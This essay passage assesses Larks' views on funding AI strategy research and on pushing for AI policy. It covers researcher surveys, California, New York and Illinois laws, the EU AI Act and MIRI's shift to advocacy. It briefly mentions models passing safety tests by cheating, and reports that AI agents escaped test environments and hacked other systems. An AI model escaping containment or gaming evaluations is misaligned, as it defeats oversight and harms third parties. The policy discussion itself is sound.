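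If that is right, a shortage of good strategy papers is not evidence that donors should stop paying for them. Rozendal and colleagues recommend funding strategy projects in the expectation that many will fail and a few will make up for the rest. They admit that some projects will very likely waste money, and that it is hard to tell which ones even afterwards, because nobody can easily trace a later decision back to a piece of research. This is a serious problem for their advice, because a donor who funds many strategy papers may never find out which ones succeeded, whereas an investor who backs many start-ups eventually learns which ones made money.

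The advice also suits large foundations better than small donors. A commenter on their article argued that a foundation with billions to spend should occasionally put a million into ideas most people think are crazy, but that small donors understandably don't want all their money wasted. Larks was writing for small donors. He could also have pointed out that difficulty alone is no reason to fund something, since some hard problems can't be solved with the information available.

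Another possibility is that the wrong people have been doing the work. One reader of Flynn's guide, who had experience of the medical establishment, thought that ten clever outsiders theorising about it would produce nonsense an insider could refute in minutes. He thought governments and AI companies might be just as hard to understand from outside. Four years later, Muehlhauser similarly advised most people who wanted to do strategy research to get experience in a key government or a leading AI company first, and ideally both. Donors could then check a researcher's experience as well as their papers.

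### How few goals they are confident in

Muehlhauser writes that Open Philanthropy had been funding AI governance since about 2015 and had struggled to find enough grants that met its standard, partly because nobody knew which "intermediate goals" were worth pursuing. These are nearer achievements that would make a good outcome more likely. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced people, who did not agree on whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier.

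Open Philanthropy did consider a few goals clearly worthwhile. Muehlhauser, who was in charge of its governance grants, gave two examples: making more people aware of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe and secure, and supporting particular lines of technical alignment research. His concession strengthens Larks' case for favoring technical research.

One commenter thought policy research was neglected. He had asked people at several institutes about gaps in it and heard repeatedly that nobody was doing the work. He also thought some goals were easy to agree on, such as equipping officials to make good decisions about AI. Muehlhauser replied that a fair amount of such work had been done privately and had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree with it. He added that there was no consensus even on the goal of equipping officials, though some objectors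 thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. In late 2022, researchers sent the survey to 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about the field, asking how they would feel about money going to each of 53 possible goals, and 107 replied. *Components of strategic clarity* makes the same complaint and adds that many researchers do not know what their colleagues are working on.

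These admissions support Larks' reluctance to push for policy more than they support the low value he places on strategy research. Flynn himself had argued in 2017 that most policy work should wait. He did not know whether AI companies should be strictly liable for accidents or whether governments should set up national laboratories, and laws are hard to reverse. Such uncertainty is a reason to do more research only if research can reduce it. Muehlhauser said that several people, including him, had tried to reduce it, and that it wasn't clear the field understood its strategic situation much better than a few years before. No one had obviously answered Max's challenge to Convergence by then, although two years is a short time.

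### From a paper to a decision

In the comments on Larks' 2018 review, another reader asked Ó hÉigeartaigh which of CSER's papers he was proudest of. His answer included a governance paper that had a practical result. Natalie Jones, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and her co-authors wrote about how British policymaking could take account of future generations. One of their main recommendations was a group in Parliament on the subject. With CSER's help, Jones and a team of students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Future Generations. CSER then provided the group's secretariat, and some CSER researchers and senior advisers helped advise it.

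The evidence that this work led to the group is fairly strong, because the recommendation was specific and the people who made it also carried it out. But they did so while still finishing the paper, so nobody in Parliament can have been responding to the published version. The students succeeded because they had worked out what they wanted and had an institute to support them. Their success is a better example of Dafoe's field-building model than of a paper changing someone's mind.

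The group's effect on AI policy is much less certain. All-party groups are informal associations of members of both houses and have no power to make law. To show that Jones' work had reduced any risk from AI, one would need to identify a later decision that the group influenced and give some reason to think ministers would otherwise have decided differently.

There is weaker evidence that research on computing power has changed decisions. *Compute governance* means influencing AI development by controlling the specialised chips it needs. Muehlhauser listed reports on the semiconductor supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, among the research he had found most informative since 2015. In the same article he suggested that a few chip companies might make some of the most important decisions about AI. He doesn't say that the reports led him to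 that view, or connect them with any particular grant. They informed someone who controlled a lot of money, which is valuable, but that isn't evidence that they changed a decision.

### Technical work that serves governance

Larks' preference is hardest to apply to *technical AI governance*, which is technical work meant to help people make and enforce rules for AI. Dafoe mentions that one kind, ways to verify what AI developers are doing, could help countries cooperate.

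Suppose two companies agree to limit the size of the systems they train. Each wants proof that the other is keeping to the limit, but neither wants to reveal its code or data. Cryptographic methods can prove that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it, and in principle a company could use one to prove how much computation it had done. This proof would only cover the chips that the company had declared. Finding undeclared chips would require sales records or the right to inspect the company's buildings, and those come from laws and contracts. Enforcing the agreement therefore requires both these legal powers and a reliable way to measure what the chips have been doing.

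Testing AI systems similarly involves both technical and governance work. A company might promise not to release a model that could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Designing a test for that ability is experimental work, and so is making sure that a model can't pass it by accident or by cheating. Larks raised this problem with the DeepMind environments, where a developer could fake a good result by giving the system information it was not supposed to have. Somebody also has to decide which score should stop a release and who may see the results, and experiments can't settle those questions.

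Muehlhauser included both technical and policy measures in a long list of possible safeguards for developers of powerful AI. They include secure hardware to protect a trained model from theft, policies for whistleblowers, tools for checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and procedures for deciding when to make one.

Larks' tags do not fit this work well. In 2021 he tagged GovAI's Ben Garfinkel's survey of new cryptographic methods as an overview, although he noted its relevance to coordination and surveillance. He tagged *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe wrote with researchers from DeepMind, as strategy and remarked that much of it was about cooperation between people. But it also discussed problems specific to machines, such as how self-driving cars could commit in advance when merging into a lane.

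Larks' replaceability test is more useful here than the labels "technical" and "policy". AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, so they will probably pay for much of the security research. They have less reason to develop tools that let a rival or a regulator check on them. A donor who followed Larks' reasoning could therefore favour research on verification over much ordinary technical safety work.

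## Whether AI policy had to wait for agreement among researchers

Larks once thought that regulation was the natural answer to the risk from AI, but by 2016 he had come to think this was a mistake. He acknowledged that year that the risk looked like what economists call a negative externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. The usual remedies are to tax the harmful activity or make those responsible pay for the damage. Since an AI catastrophe could be irreversible, there might even be a case for regulating research outright. He explained why he had changed his mind in a passage that he reprinted with few changes until 2021.

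### Why Larks opposed pushing for policy

Larks thought ministers and civil servants make policy on technical subjects in consultation with outside experts and lobbyists, so they would pass nothing useful on AI until the top machine-learning researchers agreed. In 2016 he gave Google, Carnegie Mellon and Baidu as examples of where those researchers worked.

Larks thought that pushing for policy before researchers agreed would make agreement harder to reach. Researchers might take safety advocates for ignorant opponents of progress, like campaigners against genetically modified food, and the two sides could become as hostile as those in the climate change debate. Researchers who resented safety laws would also be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily, and the laws might not work anyway. He concluded that policy outreach to the general public was "probably negative in expectation",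 meaning that it would probably do more harm than good on average.

Nuclear power was the only case Larks could think of in which scientists were fairly happy with punitive safety rules, and many of the people who first raised concerns about it were scientists themselves. From 2020 on, he added that those rules had basically ended progress in nuclear power, which greatly harmed the climate.

Larks did not say what the experts had to agree on. They could all believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still disagree about every proposed law. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the researchers disagreed about how to govern it.

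In the early reviews, Larks also limited the claim to technical subjects, "as opposed to issues that attract strong views from the general population". AI was one of those technical subjects in 2016. Once voters care about AI, politicians have reasons to act that don't depend on researchers, and the first step of the argument no longer holds.

Others in the field also disagreed about this. Ngo's *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy* describes a public discussion in which he was optimistic about people going into AI policy and strategy, while Ben Pace was pessimistic. They did not come close to finding a question whose answer would change both their minds, and later traced the disagreement to more general beliefs about where impact comes from. At the time they had few AI laws to discuss, though several exist now.

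### What AI researchers believed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling on the world to take the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

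This was the kind of warning from inside the profession that Larks thought policy needed, and it came before the American state laws on advanced AI. But a list of signatures can't show that researchers agree, because those who disagree don't sign. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's survival. The statement also left open what governments should do.

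Surveys are a better guide to what ordinary researchers think. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. Assuming that AI eventually matches humans at every task, the median respondent put the chance of extremely bad long-run results, such as human extinction, at 5%. About 70% thought society should prioritize safety research more. But they were split on whether slower or faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35% choosing slower and 39% faster.

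The median was also 5% in 2016, the year of Larks' first review, so by this measure the typical researcher was no more worried in the year of the statement than when Larks first called for patience. But the share who wanted safety research prioritized more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and by 2023 some of the most famous people in the field were saying publicly that they were afraid.

A larger survey found much less concern about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Asked for their biggest worry about AI, about 3% of researchers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, lists another 4% under alignment and control in *Are AI researchers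 concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for asking researchers to put probabilities on extinction, and note that AI Impacts, the organisation behind it, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts points out in the *FAQ* about its methods that everyone who completed the survey answered two different questions about such outcomes, and that the four versions it used got similar answers. Both surveys may be right, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, but neither found a consensus.

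There is less evidence about researchers' views on regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which AI experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covers only AI that might have experiences of its own. The public favoured regulating such AI now, while researchers were neutral on average. Researchers did want developers to adopt safeguards now, which fits Larks' hope that researchers would accept voluntary measures more readily than laws.

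### State laws in America

California considered two bills on advanced AI in two years, which offers a rough test of Larks' claim. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered only very large and expensive models. Prominent researchers publicly disagreed about the bill, with Hinton and Bengio supporting it and LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

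Newsom then asked Li and two other scholars to lead a group on what the state should do instead. Their 2025 report recommended more openness from developers. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill based partly on the report. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

| Bill | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
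| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two laws, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

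*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for developers. The state's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

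California's experience supports a weaker version of Larks' claim, that disagreement among experts makes strict laws harder to pass. The strict bill, SB 1047, failed while famous researchers were arguing about it, and the milder one passed after a critic of SB 1047 had helped with the preparatory work. However, OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom might have vetoed it even if every academic had supported it.

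Larks claimed that *no* useful policy would pass without consensus. That claim now holds only if experts came to agree after 2024, which no survey shows, or if these laws are useless. The laws are modest. Most of the leading companies had published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so SB 53 probably changed little at first. But a company can quietly drop a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead. SB 53 still lets a company weaken its framework, but requires it to publish and justify the change. Illinois has also brought back the outside audits that California lost with the veto, which suggests that a mild law can lead to a stricter one.

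### The European AI Act

In his 2021 review, Larks commented on the European Union's draft AI Act, which placed strict requirements on uses the EU considered high-risk, such as biometrics and running utilities, but exempted general AI systems outside those uses. It also seemed not to apply to systems before deployment, and it left out military AI. Larks accepted that the new institutions might one day regulate general AI, but he wrote that the EU often fails to amend clearly deficient regulations and that political attention might move elsewhere.

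The exemption was later dropped. *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, by CSER's Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), had been one of the comments on the draft. In December 2022 the member states agreed on a version with some requirements for general-purpose systems, and the European Parliament added its own the following June, after ChatGPT had made such systems famous. The rules nearly disappeared again that November. The Future of Life Institute's *Miles Apart* (2023) complained that a paper by France, Germany and Italy contained almost nothing on general-purpose models. The deal that negotiators reached in December kept the rules.

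The final Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists problems of controlling AI and aligning it with human intent among those risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

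Larks was therefore wrong to fear that attention would move away from general AI. His doubt about amendments is harder to judge, because legislators changed a draft, which is much easier than amending a law in force. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the adopted Act, but mainly to delay its rules for high-risk uses. The proposal is evidence that the EU can revise the Act, but not that it would make the Act stricter when someone finds a gap.

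His complaint about unreleased systems looks stronger now. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But the Act exempts research, and The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, notes that some lawyers think this exempts such testing. If they are right, the Act does not cover a stage of development at which AI systems have already caused trouble.

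### Whether campaigning caused a backlash

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months, the kind of public pressure that Larks had advised against. In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with the statement on extinction risk, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Larks had noticed, with some disappointment, that a 2021 survey seemed to show experts were less concerned about alignment than the general public.

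Surveys from before and after the letter should show any backlash among researchers. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and October 2023 the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But the median stayed at 5%, and support for giving safety research more priority rose from 68% to 70%, when a backlash against the field should have lowered it. More than half of those asked in 2023 thought public concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. So Larks was right that many experts see public fear as ignorant, but they had been just as dismissive the year before.

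A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought that the letter, despite the controversy, had also given European policymakers context that made their conversations with another group, The Future Society, more productive.

The clearest backlash has come from investors and executives. In 2025 some of them, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set up Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million, to oppose politicians who wanted stricter AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so the AI industry was divided.

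Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. AI did not seem to have decided many races, so the results are better evidence that supporting regulation was politically safe than that it won votes.

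They also don't show that voters were thinking about extinction. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The parties are much more divided over climate change. But Larks thought fears about unemployment were exaggerated, and warned that policies based on near-term worries could do harm. A Congress that responds to these voters could pass several AI laws without doing anything about alignment.

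### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI was the organisation Larks had supported most consistently in the early years, and its technical work was among the least political in AI safety. MIRI was disappointed by the results of that work, and in January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI wanted governments to agree internationally to stop the development of AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better.

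Bourgon gave two main reasons. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It had also noticed that many more people, including policymakers, were discussing the risk seriously since the release of ChatGPT, which made meaningful regulation more likely. Neither reason implies that Larks was wrong in 2016, when few politicians would have listened. But the first does count against his plan, because the research flywheel needs time to win researchers over and MIRI believed there was not enough left.

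In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Karanam opens by citing its title as an example of the alarm that most researchers don't share. The researchers in that survey answered in 2024, before the book came out, so their answers can't show whether it annoyed or persuaded them. Governments have not agreed to the halt that MIRI wants.

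### Who opened the way, and what the laws have achieved

Someone who agrees with Larks could say that scientists did go first. Hinton and Bengio made the subject respectable in a way activists could not have, and their warnings came before the first state laws and the final version of the EU Act. Newsom consulted academics before he signed anything. On this reading, AI resembles nuclear power, where scientists themselves raised the concerns.

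The order of events fits Larks' account, but his explanation is only partly right. He expected good technical safety papers to persuade researchers, but Hinton and Bengio have both said that the rapid progress of AI systems changed their minds. European governments had also agreed to regulate general-purpose systems five months before the statement on extinction risk. Even after the warnings, researchers still disagreed about how fast AI should advance and which dangers mattered most. A few famous scientists and a worried public were enough for moderate laws, so Larks asked for more agreement than was needed when he called for consensus.

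But Larks cared about *useful* policy, and a law can pass without making anyone safer. Evidence that one of these laws had reduced the risk would be, for example, a company holding back a dangerous model because of an audit or an order from the Commission. It is too early to expect much evidence like this, because the laws in New York and Illinois have not taken effect, Illinois' audits are more than a year away, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months.

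*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that donors should act on the political successes by moving their money from research charities, whose lobbying American law limits, to political groups that have no such limits and are much shorter of funds. This is nearly the opposite of Larks' advice. The election results suggest that such groups can win, but a donor would also need some reason to think that the laws they get passed will change how companies build AI.
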